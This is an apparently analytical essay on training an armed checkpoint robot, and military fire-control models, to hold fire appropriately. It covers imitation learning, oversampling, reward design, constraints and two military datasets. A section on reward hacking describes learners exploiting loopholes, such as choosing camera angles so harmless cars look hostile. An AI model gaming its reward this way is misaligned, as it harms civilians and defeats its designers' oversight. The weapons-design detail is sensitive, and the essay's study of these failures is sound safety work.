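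Later work has explained the fading and found partial remedies. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains it mathematically. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang and Chatterji, 2021) attributes it to the usual measure of error, −ln π(a|o), which shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident. With measures that shrink more slowly, the weights keep their effect. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, it could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 of training but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions at a similar rate, by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical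 model, training reaches the same solution with or without weights.

Developers can therefore keep some of the effect by stopping training early. Adding a penalty on large parameters also restored part of the effect for Byrd and Lipton, though its strength then influences how cautious the policy becomes. Discarding firing examples is cruder, but it did change the predictions in their experiments. To match k = 20, developers would have to discard 19 of every 20 firing records, and with them most of what the policy could learn about real attackers.

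Elkan advised leaving the data unchanged and applying the unequal costs when the system decides. Here this means training on the original records and firing only when x is above 0.952 instead of 0.5. This is simpler and easier to inspect than oversampling, and a commander can change the threshold without retraining the policy. But it relies on calibrated probabilities, which a network that has memorised its records seldom produces. It also carries over the confusion between q and p.

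Oversampling spoils calibration even when it works as intended. The policy in the first example outputs 0.31 for cars on which soldiers fired 90 per cent of the time, and an operator who sees "31 per cent" may take it for an estimate of the danger. As with a changed base rate, multiplying the output odds by k corrects this, turning 0.31 back into 0.90. The threshold must then rise from 0.5 to 0.952, or the correction will undo the effect of the oversampling.

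The correction becomes dangerous if the weights no longer affect the network's output. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 despite the weighting, and the software still multiplies the odds by 20. The corrected value is 0.994, and the system fires on cars that soldiers spared one time in ten. Developers therefore need to measure the effect of k on records kept out of training, by comparing the policy's output with how often soldiers fired.

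### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

A policy that holds fire more often than its demonstrators will also encounter situations they seldom saw. If soldiers nearly always warned cars or fired on them at 200 metres, the records contain few unwarned cars at 50 metres. A copied policy that holds fire more often may let cars come that close, where it has almost no training examples.

Researchers call the general problem compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations its demonstrator visits. Over T steps it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average, because one mistake may lead it into situations where it keeps making more. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes stayed isolated.

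Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes as a standard method. For the gate robot, it would work like this:

- Developers clone a policy from the soldiers' records.
- They run the policy in a simulator and save the situations it gets into.
- A soldier labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
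- Developers add the new examples to the old ones and retrain the policy on everything.
- They repeat the cycle and keep the version that does best in a separate check.

The records now include the unwarned car at 50 metres and a soldier's answer to it. Ross and colleagues used the method to teach programs to steer in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros., and it did better than earlier methods. They prove that the extra loss grows only as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After a late warning, a competent soldier can still use the barrier or call an operator, so u is small. A shot at a family can't be undone, so u may be as large as the greatest possible total loss, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for plain cloning.

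In more recent theory, DAgger has a smaller advantage over behavior cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that a cloned policy's shortfall need not grow with the length of the run if the total reward has a fixed range, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the policy is trained on −ln π(a|o), and it uses the same parameters at every step. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for more labels during training cannot improve on this result. Inconsistent experts, like the soldiers at the checkpoint, can be much harder to copy over long runs.

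Foster and colleagues counted the complete runs that the expert demonstrates or labels. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labels instead, and by that count asking the expert for live labels can beat cloning. On several simulated robot tasks, their version of DAgger matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. Their proof of an advantage requires the ratio of the total reward at stake to the loss from one mistake to be much larger than the ratio of a live label's price to a recorded label's. For a mistake that loses everything, the first ratio is 1 and the second is at least 1, so the proof shows no advantage. DAgger is therefore well suited to teaching a robot when to warn and where to stand, but the decision to shoot needs other protection, such as an external rule.

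The risk also depends on the kind of action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of a run when actions are continuous, like steering. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as milder for discrete choices. Firing or holding fire is a discrete choice, but driving a robot into position in front of a car involves continuous actions.

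Relabelling takes a lot of the expert's time. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calculates the burden as the time spent acting plus the time lost at each handover, whether to the person or back to the robot. If a handover takes 30 seconds and an action takes one, ten interventions of two actions each take 620 seconds, while two interventions of ten actions each take 140. The method keeps the person in control until the robot's proposed actions closely match the person's. In three simulated tasks it performed about as well as DAgger with 88 per cent fewer expert actions, although the experts were programs, not people. Nobody can responsibly let a half-trained armed robot make its mistakes at a real gate, and a soldier who labels simulator scenes at a desk, with nothing at risk, may choose differently from one on duty.

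*Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (Ford, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that uses no new labels. It trains several policies on the same few demonstrations, then rewards another policy for staying in situations where the first ones agree, which is where the demonstrations are plentiful. This closed about half of the gap between cloning and training on the true reward. An earlier version only penalised disagreement, which taught the policy to end its runs early to avoid the penalty. The same penalty could be dangerous in a weapon, because the quickest way to end an uncertain encounter at the gate may be to shoot.

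### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also match the records for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well but fails on the road, because the light stays off until something else makes the car brake. They reproduced the fault in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous move on the screen. The policy trained with the previous move on screen predicted the expert's moves better than the one trained without it, but played worse.

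Soldiers' records contain many such cues. A body camera shows the rifle coming up before each shot, so a policy may learn to fire when the rifle is up. A policy is especially likely to rely on the previous action, because a soldier at a checkpoint usually does what they did a second earlier. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats copying the previous action as a common fault in its own right. In driving simulators, this fault has produced cars that stop and then stay stopped. An armed policy with the same fault would look restrained in most tests because it would start by holding fire and continue to do so. It would also hold fire when facing an attacker, and after one shot it might keep firing.

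Oversampling can strengthen a false cue. If most hold-fire records come from one desert post, training on twenty copies of each teaches the network to associate sand with holding fire. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found a similar fault in robot arms. They trained a policy on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from camera position A and demonstrations of another filmed from position B. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera at position A, it carried out the first.

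Xing and colleagues also calculated how strongly such a dataset links an irrelevant factor to the relevant one. For two sets of records that share no backgrounds or situations, the strength of the link, from 0 to 1, is 4/(C + 4), where C is the variety of situations and backgrounds within each set, measured in bits and summed over both sets. If each of two posts supplies one background and one kind of encounter, C is 0 and the link is complete. If each post has two equally common backgrounds and two equally common kinds of encounter, C is 4 and the link falls to 0.5. The link weakens further when the posts share situations and backgrounds, so recording both tense and harmless encounters at every post should help more than recording ten times as many encounters at one post.

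Developers who cannot collect new records can remove some of the old ones. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf in one of two ways, and the background colour in the demonstrations was correlated with the correct way. The method estimates which demonstrations cause failures, and it identified those that paired one kind of pull with the white background. After these were removed, the robot succeeded in 84 per cent of trials. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where a human demonstrator looked to train the policy to focus on the same part of the image. Applying this to military systems would require soldiers to wear eye trackers.

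### Finding or making better examples

Near-miss cases, in which a soldier came close to firing and then held, add new situations near the decision boundary, which duplicating existing examples cannot do. They are rare, and armies have more reason to write a report after a shot than after a decision not to shoot. Instructors can stage them in exercises, but each one takes time and people, and an exercise with actors may leave out the confusion that made the real case close. Hoque and colleagues used a related method in LazyDAgger, adding random disturbances to the expert's actions so that the expert had to show how to recover from more positions.

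Matched pairs address the wrong-cue problem directly. Developers take one recorded scene, change a single cue and ask a soldier what they would do in each version. For example, the car brakes at the siren in one version and speeds up in the other. The road, the light and the kind of car are the same in both, so none of them can predict the answer. De Haan and colleagues used the same principle when they altered individual inputs and queried the expert, and they needed far fewer queries than DAgger. For weapons, the hard part is deciding which cue should be decisive. A pair that teaches the policy to fire when a driver accelerates builds in the assumption that frightened families do not accelerate, and lawyers as well as engineers should check that assumption.

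Simulators and image generators can cheaply supply thousands of scenes with tractors, ambulances and funeral processions, but they can also introduce a false cue. If developers generate only the hold-fire scenes and take all the firing scenes from real footage, the network may learn to hold fire when a scene looks computer-generated, and then lose that restraint in the field, where everything looks real. Developers can avoid this by generating both kinds of scene with the same tools. The nearest evidence for this approach comes from Xing and colleagues, who improved robot policies in simulation and on a real robot by altering the images in existing datasets. Their study doesn't show whether simulated people behave like frightened real people.

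Preference pairs can teach restraint even where every recorded soldier fired. Raters choose the better of two possible actions in the same situation, such as firing and warning, and training then raises the odds of the preferred action. In direct preference optimisation, a method widely used for language models, the best-fitting policy multiplies the original odds of firing by ((1 − r)/r)^(1/β), where r is the share of raters who prefer holding and β is a setting that keeps the policy close to its starting point. If 20 out of 21 raters prefer holding and β is 1, the odds of firing fall by a factor of 20, the same as with 20 copies of each hold-fire example. This works only if the original policy gives holding at least a small probability.

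With β at 0.5, the same votes divide the odds of firing by 400. If the raters are unanimous, no finite change in the odds can match their votes, so training keeps pushing the probability of firing towards zero for as long as it runs. Because the network shares parameters across situations, some of that push will carry over to cars that are attacking. Raters therefore also need to see pairs in which firing is the right answer, and someone has to decide how many.

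## Why a penalty may fail to make caution pay: the theory of reward design

If recorded decisions contain too few examples of restraint, developers can instead train the policy by trial and error and penalise wrongful shots in the reward. Suppose the robot at the gate gets 5 points for a correct shot, −100 for a wrongful one and 0 for holding fire. The firing threshold is again 0.952, so a policy that maximises this reward should be as cautious as its designers intended.

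That holds only if training applies the full penalty to every wrongful shot and holding fire has a value of 0. Small errors in either can shift the threshold a lot.

### Three ways to lose the threshold

Training algorithms usually discount later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Suppose the simulator registers harm only when a patrol reaches the car, 200 steps after the shot. With γ = 0.99, the 100-point penalty counts for only 100 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13.4. The threshold for firing falls to 13.4/18.4, or 0.73, and the robot fires on cars that have a one-in-four chance of being harmless.

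Designers could multiply the penalty by 7.5 to make up for the delay, but that corrects for only one length of delay. If the patrol arrived after 50 steps, the inflated penalty would count for about 450 and the threshold would be 0.989. Applying the penalty at the moment of the shot is simpler, and a simulator can do this because it has a record of who is in the car. Developers who train on field records can attach the harm to the shot that caused it, if someone discovered the harm.

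Wrongful shots often go unrecorded. If only one in five enters the record, the average penalty is 20 and the threshold is 20/25, or 0.80. The threshold is 0.76 if the scoring also counts the other four as correct shots and awards 5 points for each. A simulator can also miss harm, for example by counting the driver but not the passengers. If penalties are both late and often missing, a wrongful shot takes only 2.7 points off the score and the threshold is 0.35, so the robot fires on cars that are probably harmless.

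The last failure makes the robot too passive. Suppose the robot earns 0.1 points for each step it holds fire, and a shot ends the episode (one simulated encounter). With γ = 0.99, holding forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10 points. A correct shot is worth 5, so the robot never fires, even when p is 1. A per-step penalty of 0.1, perhaps for battery use, has the opposite effect. Holding forever is then worth −10, and the threshold for firing falls to 0.857 because a shot ends the penalties.

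| Change to the reward | Firing threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.952 |
| Harm registered 200 steps late | 0.73 |
| One wrongful shot in five recorded | 0.80 |
| Harm registered late and one in five recorded | 0.35 |
| 0.1 points charged for each step of holding | 0.857 |
| 0.04 points paid for each step of holding | 0.990 |
| 0.1 points paid for each step of holding | Never fires |

The last three rows also depend on when episodes end. If an episode stops as soon as the car reaches the gate, 18 steps away, a bonus of 0.1 a step adds up to at most 1.65 points and the threshold is 0.968. Müller and Kudenko (2025) make the general point in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy if episodes can end.

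Designers can look for such faults before any training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest calculating the chance of success at which a reward function scores a gamble and a safe default equally. For the gate robot, this is the firing threshold. They applied the check to published rewards for self-driving cars, comparing a completed trip, a crash halfway and a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash above staying parked. By their rough estimate, even the most cautious of the nine would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager.

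Those were research projects, one of them set in a racing game, and nobody has published a comparable review of rewards for weapons. But the arithmetic takes minutes, and lawyers and commanders can follow it. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculation because it usually serves to make learning easier and isn't part of the task. To catch a penalty that comes too late to deter, designers have to repeat the calculation with the discount they use in training. They also need to know when episodes end. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely fully described its reward, discount, time step and ending conditions.

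### Shaping, which speeds learning and leaves the aim alone

A learner that gets feedback only at the end of an episode learns slowly, so designers often add small rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. At the gate, the system might get a point for each warning it gives.

Shaping can teach the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned points for riding towards a goal and lost none for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point. The slides also give a simpler example, in which each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designers add 3 points for each step towards it. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth for long enough earns more than reaching the goal. A robot that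 earned a point for each warning might likewise sound its siren repeatedly at a family that had already stopped.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and each move from s to the next situation s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the slides, a step forward now earns 3 extra points and a step back loses 3, so the round trip loses 2 points overall and the bicycle gains nothing by circling.

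To encourage warnings this way, the designers could give a potential of 1 to every situation in which the robot has already warned the car, and 0 to the rest. With γ = 0.99, the robot earns 0.99 points for the first warning and nothing more for a second. It loses 0.01 points at each later step with the warned car and 1 point when the episode ends. After discounting, these extras add up to 0. In general they add up to −Φ of the starting situation, which is the same whatever the robot does, so potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward can change the best policy in some environments.

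Because of the same property, potential-based shaping cannot make caution the preferred choice. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in situation s by the same amount, Φ(s). At p = 0.96, firing is worth 0.8 points and holding is worth 0. If the designers give the situation a potential of 2, firing is worth −1.2 and holding is worth −2. Firing is still ahead by 0.8, and no choice of potentials can change that difference.

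Potential-based shaping does change where learning starts. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with each action's estimated value raised by the potential. A designer can therefore give the robot an initial preference for careful situations, which its own experience then corrects. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a large network may stop training well short of that policy, so some of the initial preference may survive. Relying on this would be unwise, because longer training could remove the preference even if nobody changed the reward.

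The guarantee also requires the potential to be 0 wherever an episode ends, including episodes that the software cuts off after a fixed number of steps. Müller and Kudenko stress this condition, which designers can easily break. If the designers leave a potential of 2 on the situation in which the car has turned away and the episode is over, the robot keeps those 2 points as an ordinary reward for that ending.

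So designers who want more caution have to change the reward. Raising the penalty from 100 to 500 moves the threshold for firing to 0.990. Giving the robot 2 points once for any episode that ends without a shot moves it to 0.971, though the robot also gets those points when an attacker gets through. Both options change the task, and designers should say so. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 driving papers they surveyed clearly mixed hints about good driving into the reward. Of the eight papers they studied closely, none separated the hints from the true aim. They advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

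### Limits instead of prices

Constrained reinforcement learning drops the penalty and sets a limit on harm. The designers score reward and cost separately and ask for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. At the gate, the reward could be 5 for each correct shot, the cost 1 for each wrongful shot, and d could be 0.001, or one wrongful shot per thousand encounters.

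A common way to solve the problem uses a multiplier, λ, which acts as a penalty that training adjusts. The policy learns to maximise J_R − λ(J_C − d). After each round the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. Suppose λ is 20, so the robot fires above 20/25, or 0.80, and tests in the simulator show three wrongful shots per thousand encounters. Harm is over the limit by 0.002. With η = 5,000, λ rises by 10 and the threshold becomes 30/35, or 0.857. The multiplier keeps rising until harm is down to the limit, and it falls again if the robot is well inside it.

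Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits over fixed penalties whenever a requirement is not negotiable, partly on grounds of accountability. Testers can check a limit of one wrongful shot per thousand encounters, and a commander can reject it. A penalty of 100 doesn't state an acceptable rate of wrongful shots, and an engineer who lowers it to 80 has relaxed the safety requirement in a way that looks like routine tuning.

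They also argue, on mathematical grounds, that sometimes no fixed penalty leads to the policy that the limit would select. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training can produce three policies. Over a thousand encounters, a passive one earns 0 points and causes no harm, a moderate one earns 3 and causes 4 units of harm, and an aggressive one earns 10 and causes 10. If the penalty is less than 1 point per unit of harm, the aggressive policy scores best. If it is more than 1, the passive policy does. Designers who raised the penalty step by step would see the robot switch from the aggressive policy to the passive one and never find the moderate one, which a limit of 4 units would select directly.

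The example also shows a weakness of limits. A designer could do mathematically better than the moderate policy by tossing a weighted coin before each encounter and using the aggressive policy 40 per cent of the time. This earns 4 points on average for the same 4 units of harm, but four in ten families would meet the aggressive robot.

The limit applies to an average and does not bound any single decision. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety with the same formula and notes that it is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d". An average can also hide a consistent error. If one encounter in a thousand is a harmless family on a tractor, the robot can fire on every such family and still meet a limit of one wrongful shot per thousand encounters, as long as it fires wrongly on no one else. Separate limits for each kind of road user would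 prevent that, but only for the kinds the designers think to list.

Researchers have written many other limits. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven, and three of them translate naturally to the gate:

- The expected number of wrongful shots in a month stays below a set figure.
- The probability of any wrongful shot in a month stays below a set figure.
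- The cost stays below a set figure at every step, with probability 1.

The probability of at least one wrongful shot can never exceed the expected number of wrongful shots. If a robot is expected to fire 0.01 wrongful shots a month, it has at most a 1 per cent chance of firing one that month. Designers can therefore limit the probability by limiting the average, which is easier.

A limit at every step comes closest to what the law requires, since the presumption of civilian status protects each person. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) calls such limits indispensable for avoiding accidents, and considers limits on a whole episode suitable for things like energy use. But the robot doesn't know who is in the car. If the cost is the harm itself, a limit that must hold with probability 1 forbids every shot unless p is exactly 1. The designers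 can instead use the risk as the cost, so a shot costs 1 − p and holding fire costs nothing. A limit of 0.05 at every step then forbids any shot with p below 0.95, which is the same as the floor on p that no military gain can lower. The designers have to apply this limit to the action the robot takes. If they apply it to the policy's average in each situation, a robot that fires one time in ten at p = 0.5 has an average risk of 0.05 and passes.

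Constraints also suit the nature of a ban on firing in doubt. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, observes that teaching ethics through rewards fits the view that only consequences make an action right. The thesis describes a delivery robot that has to cross a bridge with people on it. The robot treats the duty not to push anyone into the river as a constraint, and the duty to rescue someone who is drowning as a task to learn from rewards. At the gate, designers could likewise make the ban a constraint and let the robot learn from rewards how to warn well.

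The multiplier method also has practical faults. Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a policy that stays within the limit on its training data may exceed it on new data. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a subtler problem in a popular training method that rescales scores by how much they vary within a group of attempts. If the software adds up the reward and the costs before rescaling, changing one multiplier also changes the weight of everything else. If a robot had limits on both wrongful shots and blocked traffic, tightening the traffic limit could then weaken the protection against wrongful shots. Girgis and colleagues rescale the reward and each cost separately before adding them.

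### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises an average, so enough small gains can outweigh a rare disaster. Risk-sensitive methods maximise something else. One common measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 per cent. Suppose a learner can take 100 shots, each with a probability p = 0.96 of being correct. On average, 96 gain 5 points each and four lose 100 each, for a mean gain of 0.8 per shot, so an ordinary learner fires. The worst ten shots are the four wrongful ones and six correct ones, with a mean of −37, so a learner that maximises conditional value at risk holds fire. It would fire only above p = 0.995.

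For one shot with two possible outcomes, designers could get the same threshold by raising the penalty to about 1,045. Over a long series of decisions, the two methods differ. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that most risk-averse aims cannot be written as an ordinary reward, one that depends only on the present situation and action. This is because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the learner has already collected.

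That dependence would be hard to defend at the gate, because a family's protection would vary with how many points the robot had earned that week. Suppose the designers make the robot maximise the logarithm of its running total, a standard way to model risk aversion. For a single shot, it would fire above p = 0.971 with 150 points and above p = 0.955 with 1,000, because a loss of 100 matters less when the total is higher. Designers can avoid this by measuring the risk of each decision separately, which brings them back to a higher penalty or a floor on p.

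Skalse and Abate proved similar results for aims with a limit on cost, and for aims about what the robot could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. At the gate, a useful aim of the second kind would be to always keep a non-lethal option open, for example by staying far enough back that a warning has time to work. For any one environment, some ordinary reward expresses this aim, but no single reward does so in every environment. Designers would have to work out for each new site which positions leave the robot a non-lethal option.

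They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones. If only the best policy matters, a suitable reward exists for any fixed rule of behaviour that takes one definite action in each situation. They chose the stricter test because training on hard problems rarely finds the best policy, and this is probably true of the gate.

### Ending the episode at a wrongful shot

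Designers can also stop the episode as soon as the robot fires on someone it should have spared. The robot then loses V, the total reward it could have earned afterwards. If correct shots and decisions to hold let the episode continue, firing is better than holding when p(5 + V) is more than V, which gives a threshold of V/(V + 5). With V = 100 the threshold is again 0.952, without an explicit penalty.

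But V changes during the episode. If the robot can expect only 20 more points, the threshold is 0.80. On the last step V is 0, and the robot will fire on anything that has any chance of being hostile. If the robot expects to lose points over the remaining steps, it can avoid that loss by firing wrongfully. Stopping the episode must therefore be combined with a fixed penalty large enough to keep the threshold high when little reward remains.

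### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

Reward hacking means earning reward in ways the designer did not intend. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the learner is at fault, when it has correctly maximised a flawed score. They speak instead of loopholes, such as the one that led the bicycle to circle.

Missing penalties create such loopholes. The threshold of 0.80 was based on every wrongful shot having the same one-in-five chance of being recorded. Suppose instead that the scoring records all the harm by day and none at night, and that a fifth of these shots happen by day. The average chance is still one in five, but a policy that can tell day from night will learn a threshold of 0.952 by day and 0 at night. There is another loophole if the robot's own classifier decides which shots were correct. The policy can then get more reward by choosing camera angles from which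 harmless cars look hostile.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which larger models sometimes earned more of the written reward while doing worse at the true goal. It also cites a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, a learner that maximises a reward counting only some of the things people care about can do arbitrarily badly when judged on all of them. A reward that counts stopped attackers and dead civilians but leaves out wounded civilians and terrified villages is incomplete in this way.

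Learning the reward from people's comparisons of pairs of actions does not remove the problem. McKinney and colleagues point out that a learned reward can give mistakenly high scores in situations the comparisons did not cover, and a new policy trained on that reward may seek out those situations. Averaging several learned rewards lowered these mistaken scores in a small test environment. A weapon's learned reward might give a high score to firing on the tractor procession if raters had never seen such a case.

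Knox and colleagues suggest a test for loopholes. When a trained policy does something undesirable, the designers take the recorded episode, change as little as possible to remove the fault, and calculate the reward for both versions. If the faulty version scores higher, the reward has a loophole. Designers can use the test only after someone notices the bad behaviour, so it would catch an obvious fault, such as a siren that never stops, more easily than a subtle one, such as a slightly lower threshold at night.

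### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design assumes that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. As Girgis and colleagues summarise it, the method treats the written reward as a single observation of what the designer wanted. The learner considers many possible true rewards and gives more weight to those on which a policy trained on the written reward would score well in the training simulator.

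Suppose the simulator had only cars and lorries, and the reward sets a penalty of 100 for hitting a civilian in either. Under a literal reading, hitting a civilian on a tractor carries no penalty, so the robot should fire at any p above 0. But the designers may have wanted to protect civilians in cars and lorries only, or civilians everywhere, and the written reward fits both intentions equally well. If the robot gives each a probability of one half, the expected penalty on a tractor is 50 and the threshold is 0.909. If it plans for the worst of the plausible intentions, the threshold is 0.952. It could also refer the case to an operator whenever the two intentions would lead to different decisions.

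The method works only if the right intention is among the candidates and the robot recognises the tractor as something new, and detecting novelty is an unsolved problem. Girgis and colleagues consider the method useful in changing environments and prefer explicit limits in stable ones. War is a changing environment, which favours the method, but a commander can read and sign a limit more easily than a probability distribution over intentions.

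### When the penalty is too large

Making the penalty very large, to offset the ways it can shrink, can keep a system from learning when to fire. A learner that starts from nothing has to try firing to find out when firing is right. If half the simulated cars are hostile and it fires at random, the average shot earns −47.5 points. Holding fire earns 0, so the learner soon stops firing, before it has learned to tell the cars apart. From then on it gets no new evidence about attackers, so it keeps holding fire. Knox and colleagues raise the same concern about self-driving cars, where a heavy collision penalty can leave the car stuck in a policy of not moving.

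Such a robot has learned nothing about who is in the car, but only tests with clear attackers would reveal its over-passivity.

Even a learner that keeps trying needs more evidence when the penalty is larger. At p = 0.99 and a penalty of 100, the average reward for a shot is 3.95 points, with a standard deviation of about 10.4, so the learner needs about 28 shots before the average is two standard errors above 0. With a penalty of 1,000, the average reward is positive only above p = 0.995. At p = 0.999 it is about the same as in the first case, but the standard deviation is 32 and the learner needs about 250 shots. Those shots must be at targets that are almost certainly attackers, and such targets may be rare in the simulator.

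Knox and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers can start from a good policy, which for the gate robot could be one copied from soldiers. Or they can start with a small penalty and raise it to its full value as the policy improves. With the second method, the robot is reckless early in training. This is harmless in a simulator, but developers should discard any version saved before the penalty reached its full value.

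The multiplier in constrained learning produces a similar schedule, because it usually starts at 0 and rises while harm is over the limit. If it rises so fast that the robot stops firing, measured harm drops to 0 and the multiplier comes down. But a lower penalty has no effect unless the robot still fires occasionally, so developers may have to begin some episodes with an attacker in plain view.

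## Simulation experiments on training examples

Researchers rarely get records of real crews deciding when to fire. Burger, Schadd and de Reus (2022) had such records at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, for *Data-Driven Behavior Modeling of an Army Ground-Based Air Defense System (AGBADS)*. The records came from the 2021 Joint Project Optic Windmill, a European air and missile defence exercise in which real crews fired simulated missiles at simulated aircraft. A central computer logged every participant's position and speed and the time of every shot.

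The log held 543 firings by launchers of one missile system. Crews often fired several missiles at the same group of aircraft, so Burger and colleagues merged the firings into 317 salvos. For each salvo they took snapshots, starting ten minutes before the first shot or when the target came into range. This gave 5,537 data points, about 17 per salvo. Each paired a few measurements, such as the target's distance, altitude and speed, with the number of seconds until the crew fired.

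They then trained three kinds of model to predict that number and tested them on aircraft tracks kept out of training. Guessing the same number every time gave an average error of 120 seconds. A single decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that a person can read, had an average error of 70 seconds. Averaging many trees reduced the error to 46 seconds, and the best model, which combines many trees in a more complex way, reduced it to 30. Similar models predicted how many missiles a crew would fire and from which launcher, but they beat simple guesses by less.

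Burger and colleagues consider 30 seconds reasonable because the targets do not fly at extreme speeds, but that is a long time for a crew still identifying the target. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 7.5 kilometres in 30 seconds, and a crew that followed advice to fire 30 seconds too early would lose that time for identification.

The larger problem for learned restraint, which Burger and colleagues do not list among their limitations, is that all 5,537 data points in their dataset come from encounters that ended in a shot. The models can only output a number of seconds, with no value for "never". If a crew tracked an airliner for ten minutes and let it pass, the model would still predict when to fire on it. Oversampling can't help, since the data contain no hold-fire records.

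The data include delays, but only by crews that went on to fire. Crews may delay to improve the chance of a hit, and a model that copies them learns when to fire after someone has already decided to. The closest thing to a real choice comes after the first missile, when crews sometimes watch whether it hits before deciding whether to fire again. Burger and colleagues allowed for this by merging shots up to 1,000 seconds apart into one salvo, so the second decision appears only as part of a missile count.

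Someone with access to the log could partly fix this. The log records every participant, so it should include aircraft that came into range but were never engaged. The model would then have to predict the chance of a shot in, say, the next ten seconds, which can stay close to zero for a whole encounter. But the log leaves out messages within the battery, and the models had no information about orders from higher command. The data would therefore look the same whether a crew held fire because an aircraft was friendly, because another launcher had it covered, or because the missiles had run out.

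Burger and colleagues were turning the work into a tool for reviewing crews' decisions after the 2023 exercise, but no results from it appear to be public. They also suggested that such models could one day advise crews in combat on when to shoot, after more research and validation, but a model trained on this dataset would never recommend holding fire permanently.

### Other military studies

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) had the opposite gap in its data. In *Imitation learning for modelling air combat behaviour*, Gorton, Asprusten and Bråthen (2023) taught a simulated fighter to copy manoeuvres in which nobody fires. In the simplest one, the fighter flies towards another aircraft until that aircraft is within missile range, then turns round and leaves. Breaking off like this is one of the hold-fire decisions open to the robot at the gate. The demonstrations came from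 the researchers' own scripts, not from pilots.

The learning program evolved new scripts from eight kinds of building block and kept those whose flight path stayed closest to the demonstration. None of the eight blocks fires a weapon, so the copies could not fire, and the experiment did not test whether a learner would hold fire when it was able to shoot.

At first, every script flew straight past the other aircraft instead of turning away. A script could tell that the target was in range only after switching its radar to tracking, and the score did not reward that step. Gorton and colleagues added a penalty of 10,000 points for each time step at which the radar setting differed from the demonstration. After about 600 hours of simulated flight, the fighter learned to turn away.

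In the hardest scenario, where the other aircraft flew a patrol pattern, the best scripts flew in circles, which kept them fairly close to the demonstrated path throughout. Weighting the early minutes more heavily in the score fixed this, though the final script still left out the last part of the manoeuvre.

The circling aircraft looked restrained and would have passed a test that only counted wrongful shots, but it had learned nothing about when to approach or turn away. To detect this, testers have to change the situation, for instance by moving the other aircraft out of range, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

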